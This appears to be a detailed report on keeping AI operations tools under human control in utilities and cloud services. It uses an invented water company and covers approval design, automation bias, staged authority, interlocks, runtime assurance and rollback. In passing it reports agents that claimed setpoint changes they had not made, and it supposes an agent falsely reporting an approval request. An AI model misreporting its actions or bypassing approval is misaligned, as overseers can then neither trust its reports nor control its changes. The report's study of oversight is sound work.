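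The system that built on Narya has been in use since 2024. In the company blog post *Azure's shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime*, Ozturk, Boyd and colleagues credit it with a further reduction in reboots of over 36%. The post mentions randomised tests but doesn't describe the comparison behind the figure, so it is weaker evidence than either earlier trial. All three systems belong to one company and choose among a handful of actions without using a language model.

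### What a recommendation must contain

Reviewers can check a recommendation against this evidence only if it states what to change and what should happen as a result, in terms that they can test before the change and an operator can measure after it. They can't check "Switch pump 14 to standby" because it doesn't include an expected result. A checkable recommendation for one switch at the invented company might read as follows.

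| Item | Pump 14 (invented) |
|---|---|
| Target | Start pump 14B, then stop pump 14A, before 18:00 today |
| Expected effect | Flow stays near 80 litres a second. Pressure dips to 2.6 bar, give or take 0.3. The switch avoids a 2.7% risk that 14A breaks down in the next two days |
| Preconditions | 14B passed this month's test run. It is delivering flow before 14A stops. Demand is below 90 litres a second |
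| Alternatives | Leave 14A running and inspect it within two days: 2.7% risk of a breakdown first. Take no action until the next weekly assessment: about 8% |
| Signs of success | Within ten minutes, flow is within 5% of 80 litres a second and pressure is above 2.3 bar. Within a week, a fitter finds wear in 14A's bearing |
| How to reverse it | If pressure stays below 2.3 bar for 30 seconds, restart 14A, then stop 14B. This is possible only until fitters dismantle 14A |

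Of the two signs of success, steady pressure shows that the switch worked, and a worn bearing shows that there was a reason for it. Zhao and colleagues similarly note that a software command can succeed without the service recovering. The time limit on reversal is also easy to overlook. Once 14A has been taken apart, the company cannot switch back to it if 14B fails, so a fitter should wait until 14B has run normally for a day or so before starting work on 14A.

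The 2.7% risk of waiting two days is the 27% chance that an alert is right multiplied by an assumed 10% chance that a real fault causes a breakdown in that time. Stating this risk lets a reviewer compare it with the risk of switching first. After a year's shadow trial with no harmful recommendations, the company could claim only that fewer than 2.1% of recommendations would do harm. If a harmful switch and a breakdown are equally bad, this slightly favours switching first. But if a fitter can reach the pump within four hours, the risk of waiting falls to about 0.2%, and the evidence no longer supports switching first.

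After each switch operators make, the company should record the measured pressure next to the predicted 2.6 bar, and the fitter's finding next to the diagnosis. A few dozen such pairs would test the simulator on the changes the tool recommends, which may differ from the ones engineers used to make.

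## Arranging human approval so that it catches errors

Someone at the hypothetical water company now has to read the recommendation for pump 14 and approve or refuse it. Their approval is a safeguard only if they would have refused a bad recommendation.

### What an approver needs

An approver needs time to check each recommendation. At 20 minutes each, the company's 142 recommendations would take about 47 hours a year, so time is short only when an alert arrives during an emergency. If nobody answers, the request should expire and the pump should stay as it is.

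The approver also needs information that doesn't come from the tool. If a loose sensor misled the tool, its trend on the approver's screen will mislead the approver too. The approver can instead check a flow meter or call a fitter at the station. According to the American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*, participants in an international nuclear project wanted similar protection for high-stakes decisions, such as checking AI output against fixed rules or a physics model.

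Approvers must be able to diagnose a pump without the tool, and they need the authority to refuse its recommendations without asking a manager. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), a paper on nuclear safety reviews, warns that schedule pressure and the risk of reputational harm can undermine a formal duty to review independently. Approvers also have an incentive to accept the tool's advice, because they can blame the tool if the advice is bad but have to explain the breakdown if they refuse good advice. The company can correct this by examining a sample of approvals as closely as it examines refusals.

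Approvers should remain responsible even when they aren't penalized for refusing. Stein cites experiments in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors with automation, while having to comply with a procedure was less effective at preventing errors. The company should therefore hold approvers responsible for how they checked, not for whether a reasonable refusal turned out to be right.

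Refusing should also take no more effort than approving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. A screen where people can approve with one click but must write a reason to refuse creates the same problem. The water company could ask for one line in either case, naming the reading behind the decision.

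### Approving each action, supervising, or approving a policy

People can control a system in three main ways, which differ in when the person decides.

| Arrangement | What the person does | Where it fits | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Agrees before anything happens | Infrequent changes with serious consequences | Approval becomes a habit |
| Supervision with power to stop | Watches the system act and interrupts if necessary | Steady operation in which harm develops slowly | The supervisor notices too late |
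| Approval of a policy in advance | Sets the permitted actions, limits and conditions | Actions too fast or too numerous to review singly | Something happens that the policy didn't foresee |

If nobody responds, a system that needs approval leaves the pump as it is, while a system that acts unless stopped switches it. The power to stop a change therefore prevents damage only if the operator can react in time. If a bad switch can burst a main in 30 seconds and the operator needs two minutes to notice, the main will burst before the operator can intervene.

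Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, match arrangements like these to tasks in critical infrastructure, pairing predictive maintenance with supervision, and service restoration and reconfiguration with approval of each action. The water company's tool falls into both groups because it predicts faults and then recommends reconfiguring the station. Sharma and Pursiainen expect operators to combine the arrangements. The company could have engineers approve the list of pumps, have an operator approve each switch, and let the control room stop a switch halfway.

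The software should enforce the approval. Bilal and colleagues class approvals, along with policy checks and rollback rules, as gates that an agent cannot bypass. In practice, the program that runs the switching sequence would not start without a valid approval for that pump, even if the agent reported that it had asked for one.

People who approve a policy never see the individual cases, so they need a different kind of evidence. Before they sign, someone should run the proposed rule on last year's 142 recommendations and show them which switches it would have allowed. Removing the approver of individual switches is a separate decision about the tool's authority.

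### Why people approve wrong advice

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. In an error of omission, a person does nothing because the machine raised no alert. An approval step can catch only the first kind. At the water company, the tool misses two faults a year. It gives operators nothing to approve in those cases, and operators who trust it may stop looking for faults themselves.

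Stein describes cockpit simulations in which pilots followed automated recommendations that contradicted other evidence. Some shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, after saying beforehand that they wouldn't. An operator's assurance that they always check recommendations is therefore weak evidence that they do.

A reliable tool can make the problem worse, because people learn that checking seldom finds anything. Suppose 5% of the water company's recommendations, about seven a year, are harmful, and five operators share the approvals. Each operator would see one or two harmful recommendations a year and could go many months without a good reason to refuse one.

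Alarm fatigue has a different cause. People who receive many alarms, or many false ones, respond to them more slowly or stop responding. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a presentation from a US national laboratory, mentions floods of 1,000 alarms an hour. The laboratory proposes a language-model assistant to help operators handle them, but Sharma and Pursiainen warn that a continuous stream of AI alerts and insights can also overwhelm operators. The water company's tool raises fewer than three alerts a week, but 73% of them are false. Its operators could learn to ignore the alerts or to approve the switches without thinking, since both save the effort of checking.

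In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation can cause operators to lose skill. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. People are left to do the tasks that were too hard to automate, watch the machine, and take over when it fails. Taking over requires practice, but the machine now does the routine work that used to provide it. At the water company, the tool would diagnose the ordinary worn bearings and leave the engineers the blocked intakes and swapped sensors, with fewer ordinary cases to practice on. CIGRÉ, an international association of power-system engineers, similarly warns that reducing human oversight can weaken people's understanding of how AI-driven outcomes affect operations.

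### Experiments with wrong advice

There are few measurements of how often qualified control-room operators accept wrong AI advice, but the methods for collecting them are more developed. According to CORDIS, the EU's research information service, the AI4REALNET project has defined 62 performance measures and 12 scenarios for grids, railways and air traffic, with protocols for assessing workload and trust.

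The closest recent study is from air traffic control. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers watched two AI agents direct aircraft in a simulated sector and commented aloud. The display showed which aircraft an agent had treated as relevant. The controllers could see that one agent, Hawk, was responding to a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one. The gap was closing at only 12 knots, which one controller called "basically nothing", so they concluded that Hawk was too cautious. The display helped them find the reason for a mistake. But their task was to comment on the agents, which probably made them more critical than an operator who approves changes routinely.

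Other experiments have measured how often people accept advice, although on simpler tasks. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants received advice from a decision aid about which way to manoeuvre. They followed it in 75.3% of trials when it was right and in 56.6% when it was wrong. When the advice was wrong, participants who saw more of the aid's reasoning followed it in 60.6% of trials, compared with 51.3% for those who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

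At those rates, the water company's operators would approve about four of the seven harmful recommendations each year and refuse about 33 of the 135 others. Laboratory rates may not apply at a pumping station, but they are a reason not to assume that an approver will catch nearly every harmful recommendation.

The results on explanations conflict. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that explanations helped people who were managing uncrewed vehicles, but that showing them the aid's confidence did not improve accuracy, decision time or workload. Some earlier studies had found that graded alarms helped people who were doing a second task at the same time, as control-room operators usually are. Until the water company has tested confidence displays with its own operators, it should use the tool's confidence to decide which alerts need the most careful review, and not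 rely on a displayed percentage to make operators more careful.

Medical studies show how much wrong AI advice can harm people's decisions. Stein cites a randomised study of clinicians in 13 US states, in which accurate AI raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points and systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased AI came with explanations, the loss was 9.1 points, which was not a significant improvement. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* describes a patient-monitoring exercise with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. More accurate predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%. When the predictions were most wrong, their decisions became more than 100% worse on the researchers' measure, even though the screen also showed data that didn't support the prediction.

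Experienced staff may do better than these students, although the pilots who shut down engines were experts too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. Where experts did a task from their own job, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found participants from the US Military Academy less prone to automation bias than the general public, and it recommends training in decision-making and in AI. The two groups differ in more than training, so the comparison doesn't show how much a course would help.

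### Nissist and the 20 on-call engineers

Nissist, the Microsoft system that executes steps from troubleshooting guides, is one of the few operational AI systems with a published user experiment. In *Nissist*, An, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave the same five past incidents to 20 on-call engineers, some of them new to the job. Each engineer handled some of the incidents with Nissist and the rest by hand, and each incident was handled both ways equally often.

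| Incidents | Resolved without human intervention | Steps that needed a person | Reduction in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 77.19% | 11.28% | 98.93% |
| Hard | 52.63% | 15.79% | 94.85% |

A simple incident that took an hour by hand would take about 39 seconds with Nissist, which would leave an engineer almost no time to check anything. An and colleagues count an incident resolved without a person as a success, and they didn't measure how often engineers accepted a wrong step. Their five incidents are also too few to represent the range that an on-call team handles.

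Nissist divides the work according to what its software can do, but a step that is easy to automate may still be dangerous. The water company should instead decide which steps need human approval by looking at the consequences of each step, using its table of changes by severity and reversibility.

*Human-in-the-loop runbook improvement with agentic support automation* describes a different arrangement, in which the AI guides a human operator through the written procedure, evaluates the outcome, and suggests edits where the procedure had gaps. It was used for 17 weeks, across 232 production incidents. This arrangement keeps the operator in practice at carrying out the steps, and anyone can review the edits later without time pressure.

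### Whether a person should always decide

NERC, the North American grid's standards body, advised in November 2024 that system operators should keep the final decision when they use AI. This fits its existing requirement for certified operators in control rooms. An operator may also know things that the tool has no data on, such as a repair crew working beside a line.

However, human approval can be too slow. Sharma and Pursiainen accept fully automated operation for balancing load within milliseconds and for stopping cascading electrical failures, provided that design safeguards assure its safety. No operator could read a recommendation in that time. Grids already depend on protective relays that open circuit breakers in a fraction of a second without human approval. Engineers approve the relay settings beforehand, so people still decide when a breaker should open, but they do so by setting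 a general rule.

The two positions therefore conflict mainly over events that last from several seconds to a few minutes, in which a person could respond but might respond badly. For these, the owner has to compare the harm an approver prevents with the harm caused by refusals and delays. Suppose the water company's approvers catch 70% of the seven harmful recommendations and wrongly refuse 10% of the good ones. They prevent about five harmful switches a year but leave three or four worn pumps running. If one in ten of those pumps breaks down before an inspection, that adds about 0.4 breakdowns, so approval is clearly worth having. But if most of the pumps would fail within a minute of the alert, waiting for approval could do more harm than it prevented. An automatic switch with an independent check of the standby might then be safer.

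### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

The water company can plant harmful recommendations among the real ones and count how many its operators refuse. This measures how well its own operators catch errors, which the experiments can't show. Stein recommends periodic blind tests of this kind and treats a falling detection rate as a possible early sign of growing automation bias.

Suppose operators catch 21 of 30 planted errors. The catch rate is 70%, but with only 30 cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 85%. The next table shows what different catch rates would mean if 5% of the 142 yearly recommendations were harmful.

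| Catch rate | Harmful recommendations that pass each year |
|---|---|
| 85%, the top of the interval | 1.1 |
| 70%, the measured rate | 2.1 |
| 51%, the bottom of the interval | 3.5 |
| 40% | 4.3 |
| 98.6% | 0.1, the company's tolerance |

Approval alone won't meet the tolerance of one harmful switch in ten years. Operators would need to catch 98.6% of harmful recommendations, and to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence, they would need to catch 212 planted errors in a row. Adding an independent flow check that stops 19 in 20 of the remaining harmful switches would cut them from 2.1 a year to about 0.11, slightly above the limit of 0.1. But this reduction applies only to harm that shows up in the standby's flow.

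The planted errors should cover the different ways a switch can do harm. If reviewers caught 21 out of 30, they might have caught all ten cases with a standby under repair, eight of ten with a blocked intake, and three of ten with swapped sensors. The company would then know to work on sensor labels.

The test also has to be safe. If software carries out the switch after approval, it can discard a planted command and tell the operator at once. If operators carry out the switch by hand, the company should run the test on a training copy of the screen. Operators should know that tests happen but not when. Thirty planted errors in one year would raise the share of harmful recommendations from 5% to 22%, and people probably look harder when errors are common. Spreading the test over two or three years would give a more realistic but slower result.

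Operators could catch every planted error by refusing everything, so the company has to count wrong refusals as well. *Interacting with fallible AI* scores people's responses to deliberately wrong advice with signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell good from bad from a general tendency to say no. The usual measure of that ability is

*d′* = *z*(share of harmful advice refused) − *z*(share of good advice refused)

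where *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. An operator who refuses 70% of harmful advice and 10% of good advice scores about 1.8. One who refuses 70% and 40% scores about 0.8, despite having the same catch rate. Zero means that the operator can't tell them apart.

Two features of laboratory studies would improve the test. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, participants first judged the same material without advice, which showed how much the advice changed their performance. If the company's engineers spot 90% of unsafe switches unaided but only 70% when the tool recommends them, the tool is weakening their judgement. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, the aid sometimes made a small error in its reasoning but still recommended the right choice. Including such cases would stop engineers from passing the test by rejecting every recommendation in which they notice a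 flaw.

### Five design choices and their evidence

The first choice is to have operators form a view before they see the advice. Stein recommends this only for safety-significant conclusions because of the added burden. Kang, in *A Deliberate Cognitive Friction Framework for AI Overreliance Mitigation in Nuclear MCRs*, proposes a similar approach for nuclear control rooms, using deliberate friction to stop operators from accepting the AI's output automatically. Designers first decide when operators will see the AI's conclusion, then adjust the type and strength of the friction to the plant's state, the complexity of the information and the time left. The proposal has no reported test. Medical evidence suggests that forming a view first gives only partial protection. In studies that Stein cites, clinicians changed a correct first answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases after seeing automated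 guidance.

An operator's early view can also be hard to give up when it is wrong. *Biased decision making in realistic extra procedural nuclear control room scenarios* (Andersen, 2018) discusses confirmation bias, the tendency to look for information that supports what one already believes. The water company's operators could write down their first diagnosis and which reading would change their minds. When the tool's output conflicts with that diagnosis, they would check that reading first.

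Putting raw data beside the advice makes checking quicker. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, designed a display that shows several candidate diagnoses, the readings behind them, whether the sensors appear valid, and the time left before the reactor would trip. The paper describes the design but not its effect on operators. GridOptions also avoids giving operators a single recommendation to accept or reject, which Leyli-abadi and colleagues say reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance. In the nursing study, a bad prediction misled participants even though contradictory data was on the screen, so the display alone isn't a dependable safeguard.

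Requiring a second approver for severe changes can catch more errors, but the two approvers often don't work independently. If they did, two people who each catch 70% of errors would together catch 91%. Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to irregularities that the automation had failed to flag, and suggests that each reviewer may assume someone else has checked. For a switch to the only standby on a main, the second approver should therefore decide without seeing the first one's answer, and should use different information. A fitter at the station who looks at the standby's valve would add more than a second operator who looks at the same screen as the first.

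Little direct evidence supports any particular limit on approvals per shift. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested specialist military operators who used automated cues to detect undersea threats, both when alert and after about 24 hours awake. The tired operators had no session without the cues, so the experiment can't isolate how the aid affects tired people. The water company could set a provisional limit of, say, five approvals a shift and adjust it if reviewers miss planted errors more often late in a shift. A heatwave could bring 20 alerts in a day, and any beyond the limit should go to another qualified person in order of urgency. The pumps should stay as they are until someone has reviewed the alert.

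Regular practice without the tool is the most direct answer to Bainbridge's problem. Stein reports that aviation training works better when pilots experience deliberate automation failures than when instructors only warn them that failures can happen. The company could hide the tool's output from its engineers for one week in ten. About four faults would develop in those weeks each year. Staff find 75% of faults unaided and the tool finds 95%, so the practice would lead to about 0.8 more missed faults a year. One engineer outside the exercise could keep reading the alerts and step in if a pump was in danger, which would prevent most of these extra misses.

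## Widening and withdrawing the authority to apply changes

Once approval works reasonably well, the invented company's operators will probably ask why they still have to make each approved switch by hand. The tool could run the approved sequence itself, and later it might switch some pumps without approval. The company can widen the tool's authority in steps, provided each step is based on evidence from the previous one and somebody can reverse it the same day.

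### Five stages, and what sends the tool back

The stages follow the order in which the company collects its evidence. All the entries in the table are invented.

| Stage | Evidence needed to enter | What the tool may do | Who is responsible | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Past faults with checked causes, and the time each record arrived | Diagnose recorded faults | The engineer who runs the tests | Later information leaked into the test, so the test starts again |
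| Shadow mode | A replayed year within the limits on missed faults and false alerts | Log recommendations that operators don't see | The engineer who reads every alert | Missing readings, or too many missed faults: back to replay |
| Advice (L1) | A year in shadow mode without a harmful recommendation | Recommend a switch | The operator who approves it | A harmful switch, or too few planted errors caught: back to shadow mode |
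| Supervised change (L3) | Interlock tests, and a rehearsed rollback at each type of station | Run a switch that an operator has approved | The approving operator | A failed rollback or a bypassed approval: back to advice |
| Bounded automatic change (L4) | Measured results from supervised switches of the same kind | Switch listed pumps within set limits | The manager who signed the policy | A harmful switch, or any action outside the limits: back to supervised change |

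An agent that only investigates (L2) belongs at the advice stage because people still make every change, but it also has to pass the read-only tests.

The company should assign a stage to each kind of change, because one tool can be at several stages at once. The tool might automatically switch pumps that share their load, while an operator still makes every switch to the only standby on a main. Zhao and colleagues similarly expect higher authority to take the form of many narrow permissions rather than one general operator.

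They also list questions for reviewers to answer before the system gets more authority. Reviewers should know which data support each of the system's claims, which tools it can call, and which of those calls change the plant. They should also know how the system expresses uncertainty, what confirms a recovery or triggers a rollback, and which test setting supports the authority requested. The review should stop if nobody can identify the calls that change the plant.

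Withdrawing a system's authority needs as much planning as widening it. Dai and colleagues would widen a system's autonomy only when each aspect of its assurance, such as the ability to detect a problem or recover from it, has a measurable signal, a response chosen in advance and a named person to escalate the problem to. Zhao and colleagues suggest tracking how often the system abstains, how often people override it and how often they reverse its changes.

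The water company could use rollbacks as one signal for reducing the tool's authority. Suppose operators normally reverse 2% of switches, and the rule is to reduce authority after four rollbacks in the last 50 switches. If the rate hasn't changed, a given run of 50 switches has about a 2% chance of triggering the rule. If the true rate has risen to 10%, the chance is about 75%. But 50 switches take roughly four months, so the rule is too slow to use alone. A single switch followed by harm should suspend the tool's authority at once, even if the switch later turns out not to have caused the harm.

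Withdrawing the tool's authority should require less evidence than granting it. The operator on duty should be able to move the tool down a stage without asking anyone, while only the responsible manager should be able to move it up again. Withdrawing authority also requires enough trained staff to do the work by hand. If the company has cut its night shift because the tool switches pumps by itself, it can't easily return to supervised switching.

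### The safeguards around a single switch

Suppose the company has reached the supervised stage, and an operator approves the switch from pump 14A to its standby, 14B. Several safeguards then apply, but each misses a different kind of problem.

| Safeguard | For pump 14 (invented) | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Action envelope | The pair is on the list, demand is below 90 litres a second, and the network has had fewer than two switches this hour | A harmful switch that nobody thought to exclude |
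| Precondition check | 14B passed this month's test and has no open repair | An out-of-date repair record |
| Interlock | A separate controller keeps 14A running until a meter confirms flow from 14B | Harm that doesn't affect the standby's flow |
| Limited first application | 14B runs beside 14A for five minutes | Trouble that takes hours to develop |
| Outcome check | Flow and pressure are within limits ten minutes after the switch | Anything the meters don't measure |
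| Rollback | 14A restarts, then 14B stops | Damage already done |
| Stop control | The operator halts the sequence partway | A problem the operator notices too late |

The *action envelope* specifies which actions the tool may take, on which targets, and under what limits and conditions. It limits the number of switches per hour because switches that are safe individually can cause problems together. If a faulty data feed made 20 pumps look worn at once, each switch might be permissible, but 20 in an hour could disturb the whole network.

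Writing the envelope is hard. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an AI system that ran the cooling plant at two large sites. The building managers could tell whether a situation broke a rule, but they had never had to write all their rules down. The team ended up with 59 limits on the system's actions and 24 on results such as temperatures. Sometimes the limits on actions conflicted and no action was allowed. An envelope therefore needs a rule for that case. At the water company, the rule would be to leave the pumps alone and call an operator.

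Software can enforce limits on actions exactly, by discarding any command that breaks one, but it can enforce limits on results only as well as it can predict those results. The water company can guarantee that the tool never stops an unlisted pump, but not that the pressure will stay above 2.3 bar after a permitted switch.

A *precondition check* and an interlock may test similar conditions, but the program running the switch performs the precondition check, so a bug in that program could skip it. An interlock blocks the command independently of that program. The envelope also belongs outside the model. Zhao and colleagues would keep credentials and general command-line access away from the model and have the interface enforce the limits. Bilal and colleagues separate permission to draft a change from permission to apply it, so a system can prepare a complete switching sequence without being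 able to run it.

The outcome check should use the station's own meters rather than the tool's report, because the agents on the Korean air-handling plant reported setpoint changes they hadn't made. The stop control has to work even when the tool has crashed. The sequence leaves at least one pump running if it starts pump 14B before stopping pump 14A and an operator halts it partway, but halting it partway could leave no pump running if it stops 14A first.

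### How often a harmful switch gets through

The company can now estimate whether approval and the interlock together meet its limit of one harmful switch in ten years. Earlier calculations assumed a flow check that misses one harmful switch in 20. Suppose that tests with every kind of harm, including some that a flow meter can't detect, show that the interlock misses 10%. Then

harmful switches a year = 142 × share harmful × share reviewers miss × 0.10

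| Recommendations that are harmful | Harmful ones that reviewers catch | Harmful switches a year | One about every | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70% | 0.21 | 5 years | No |
| 2.1% | 70% | 0.09 | 11 years | Yes |
| 2.1% | 51% | 0.15 | 7 years | No |
| 2.1% | No reviewer | 0.30 | 3.4 years | No |

The 2.1% is the upper limit from a clean year in shadow mode. The reviewers' measured catch rate is 70%, and 51% is the bottom of its confidence interval. The company therefore passes only if it uses the cautious figure for the tool and the measured figure for its staff. An assessor who wanted both figures to be cautious would refuse, and improving the interlock would be cheaper than waiting for more alerts. To pass with reviewers at 51%, the interlock could miss at most 6.8% of harmful switches, which 43 successful test blocks in a row would demonstrate at 95% confidence. Without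 a reviewer, the limit would be 3.4%, which would take 88 blocks.

Multiplying the rates assumes that the safeguards are independent, meaning that reviewers are as likely to catch a harmful switch the interlock would miss as any other harmful switch. Results from the planted errors suggest that they are not, because reviewers caught only three of the ten cases with swapped sensors but nearly all of those with a standby under repair or a blocked intake. If these three kinds of harm are equally common and the interlock misses only swapped-sensor cases, its 10% overall miss rate means that it misses 30% of those cases. Reviewers miss 70% of the same cases. The share of harmful switches that passes both safeguards is then ⅓ × 0.3 × 0.7 = 7%, compared with 3% from multiplying the averages, although neither safeguard's average has changed. At a 2.1% rate of harmful switches, one gets through about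 every five years.

In the worst case, reviewers miss every error that the interlock misses, so their approval adds no protection. The company can check for such overlap by testing both safeguards on each planted error and counting the errors that neither stops. It should also retest the reviewers after installing the interlock, because people may check less carefully once they know that something else will catch their mistakes.

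### When a simple controller takes over

An interlock suits a change that happens once, such as switching a pump. For an AI system that adjusts equipment continuously, engineers can use *runtime assurance*. A complex controller runs the plant in normal conditions, while a monitor tracks a few measurements. When these approach a limit, the monitor switches control to a simpler, thoroughly verified controller. Engineers then have to prove that the monitor and the simple controller are safe, which is far easier than proving that a neural network is safe.

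The monitor must hand over while the simple controller can still recover. Suppose the water company lets an AI system adjust pump speeds to save electricity, with a fixed-speed program as the fallback. The main must stay above 2.0 bar. In the worst case the pressure falls by 0.01 bar a second, the fallback needs 20 seconds to stop the fall, and the meter reads up to 0.1 bar too high. The monitor must act at

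2.0 + 0.01 × 20 + 0.1 = 2.3 bar

This assumes that the monitor detects the drop immediately. If it checked the pressure only once a minute, it would have to act at 2.9 bar, and a main that normally runs at 3.0 bar would spend much of its time on the fallback. The same arithmetic shows a weakness in the recommendation for pump 14, which restarts the old pump after 30 seconds below 2.3 bar. If the pressure kept falling at the worst rate, and 14A also needed 20 seconds to take effect, the main would drop to 1.8 bar. With a five-second wait, it would drop only to 2.05 bar, but a meter error of 0.1 bar would use up that margin, so the trigger pressure would also have to be higher.

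Runtime assurance works only where a safe fallback exists. Fixed pump speeds are safe on an ordinary day but perhaps not when a main has burst. The monitor also protects only against what it measures, so a pressure monitor won't detect contaminated water. Engineers need to test the fallback regularly, since a program that runs twice a year can break without anyone noticing. They also have to decide who returns control to the AI system, because an automatic return could make the two controllers alternate every few minutes.

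### Google's data-centre cooling

Google made the best-known move from advice to direct control, in cooling its data centres. Cooling a data centre means choosing settings for pumps, chillers and cooling towers, and the best combination changes with the weather and the computing load. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, July 2016) described neural networks that recommended these settings. One group of networks predicted the site's energy efficiency, and two other groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so that the system could reject settings that would break a limit. In a live test, the recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by 40%.

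At first, operators checked the recommendations and carried them out themselves. They told the developers that this took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether the system could achieve similar savings without that work. By August 2018, when Gamble and Gao published *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, the system was directly controlling the cooling in several data centres. Every five minutes, it takes readings from thousands of sensors and chooses settings. The local control system checks the settings before applying them.

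Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards.

- The system estimates its confidence in each action and discards doubtful ones.
- The AI system and the local controls each check an action against their own limits.
- Software continuously monitors for broken limits.
- If the AI system breaks one, control passes automatically to a neutral state.
- Transfers are smooth, to avoid sudden changes in the equipment.
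- The cloud software and the site stay in constant communication.
- Conventional rules are ready to take over.
- Operators can override the AI system at any time.

This is close to runtime assurance, although Gamble and Gao don't use the term or describe a formal proof for the fallback rules. When Google gave the new system control, it also limited the system to a narrower range of settings and accepted smaller savings as a result. It planned to widen the range later. The water company could likewise start by letting the tool automatically switch only some of the pumps it already advises on.

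The reported improvement grew from 12% at the launch of direct control to around 30% nine months later. It measures energy used per unit of cooling against the sites' own past performance, so it isn't directly comparable with the 40% from 2016. Part of it could come from other changes over the period. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that published savings of this kind may be a poor guide to what operators would achieve at their own sites. Google's accounts also give less information about safety than about savings, because they omit how often the system broke a limit and how often the fallback took over.

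The later trials by Luo and colleagues, from DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane, had a better design. The AI system and Trane's conventional controls ran each plant on alternate days for three months. The team dropped the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. Savings were 9% at a university and 13% at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. The AI system kept within the limits on results about as often as the conventional controls did, and both sometimes broke them, partly because some limits were too tight. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes this evidence as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

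The trials also exposed a problem that any company with years of tidy records might have. The old controls had followed fixed rules, so the same actions recurred throughout the data. Models trained on it often predicted energy use from the weather and the load alone, regardless of the action. Their predictions looked accurate but were useless for choosing an action. Luo and colleagues found this by changing one setting at a time, such as raising a chiller's target temperature by half a degree Fahrenheit, and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. The water company should run a similar test before it lets the tool choose between pumps.

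### What language-model systems have been allowed to do

Google's system uses neural networks trained on sensor data. Systems built on language models have much less of a record of making changes. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 of them, found in a search that ended in August 2026, and classified each by what it did in its developers' tests rather than what they intended it to do.

| Authority exercised in tests | Systems |
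|---|---|
| L1: Advice | 14 |
| L2: Read-only investigation | 6 |
| L3: Supervised change | 0 |
| L4: Bounded automatic change | 2 |

The two systems that can act are Nissist, whose evidence comes from the study with 20 on-call engineers, and STRATUS, which its developers tested on benchmarks. Neither has been tested in a controlled comparison in production, as Narya was. The row for supervised change is empty, so the audit gives the water company no example to copy for its next stage.

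Companies nonetheless use such agents in production. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of published studies, covers XiHe, which assisted with more than 3,000 incidents in a year and cut the time to find a root cause by 25.8%. Another system, DualLane, had a 7.1% rate of agent-induced errors after more than a year. A buyer would want to know how many of those errors reached a live service. Every such report in the review comes from the company that built the agent, and nobody has independently replicated the results.

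### STRATUS and the promise to undo

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) treats each repair to a cloud service as a transaction, a group of commands that the system either keeps or undoes as a whole. This is meant to guarantee that a repair won't leave the service worse off.

1. The repair agent records the state of the service.
2. It runs up to 20 commands.
3. It calculates how severe the problem now is.
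4. If the severity is no higher than before, the changes stay. Otherwise an undo agent restores the recorded state.

Severity is a weighted sum:

severity = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service commitments + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines

A complete outage counts as infinitely severe. The guarantee holds because, if the severity starts at 15, a repair that stays can't raise it above 15, and a repair that fails returns it to its previous value. The same is true of every later attempt, so the severity is at most 15 after any number of attempts.

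The proof depends on three assumptions: only one agent can change the service at a time, undoing a repair restores the recorded state exactly, and each attempt has a limited length. The software enforces the first by locking out the other agents. For the second, it allows only actions that have a matching undo, and it replaces some destructive commands with recoverable ones. For example, it moves a file to a backup instead of deleting it.

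Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfectly undoing every conceivable change remains difficult in practice, especially when a change affects an application's own data or an outside system. The lock covers only STRATUS's agents, so if an engineer changed the same settings during a repair, an undo could erase that work.

The guarantee also doesn't cover severity during an attempt. In one example, a bad repair raises it from 15 to 24 and then to 30 before the undo brings it back to 15. Customers may see the system at 30, although other agents never do. Because severity is a sum, it can also fall when a repair does more harm than good. If an alert counts for 1 and a broken commitment for 5, a repair that clears six minor alerts and breaks one commitment lowers the severity and stays in place.

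In a test environment, the ability to undo changes made a large difference. STRATUS, using GPT-4o, solved nine of 13 repair problems. It solved only two without retries, and three with retries but no undo, because each failed repair left a worse starting point for the next. On another benchmark it solved nine of 18 problems, but eight of its repairs relied on the injected faults disappearing when the software restarted, which a real misconfiguration wouldn't do. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models would probably solve more of the problems, but they still couldn't undo an irreversible action.

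*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) points out that software developers can restore earlier versions with little effort, while in most other fields the effects of an action are immediate and often permanent. This limits how far the method transfers to physical plant.

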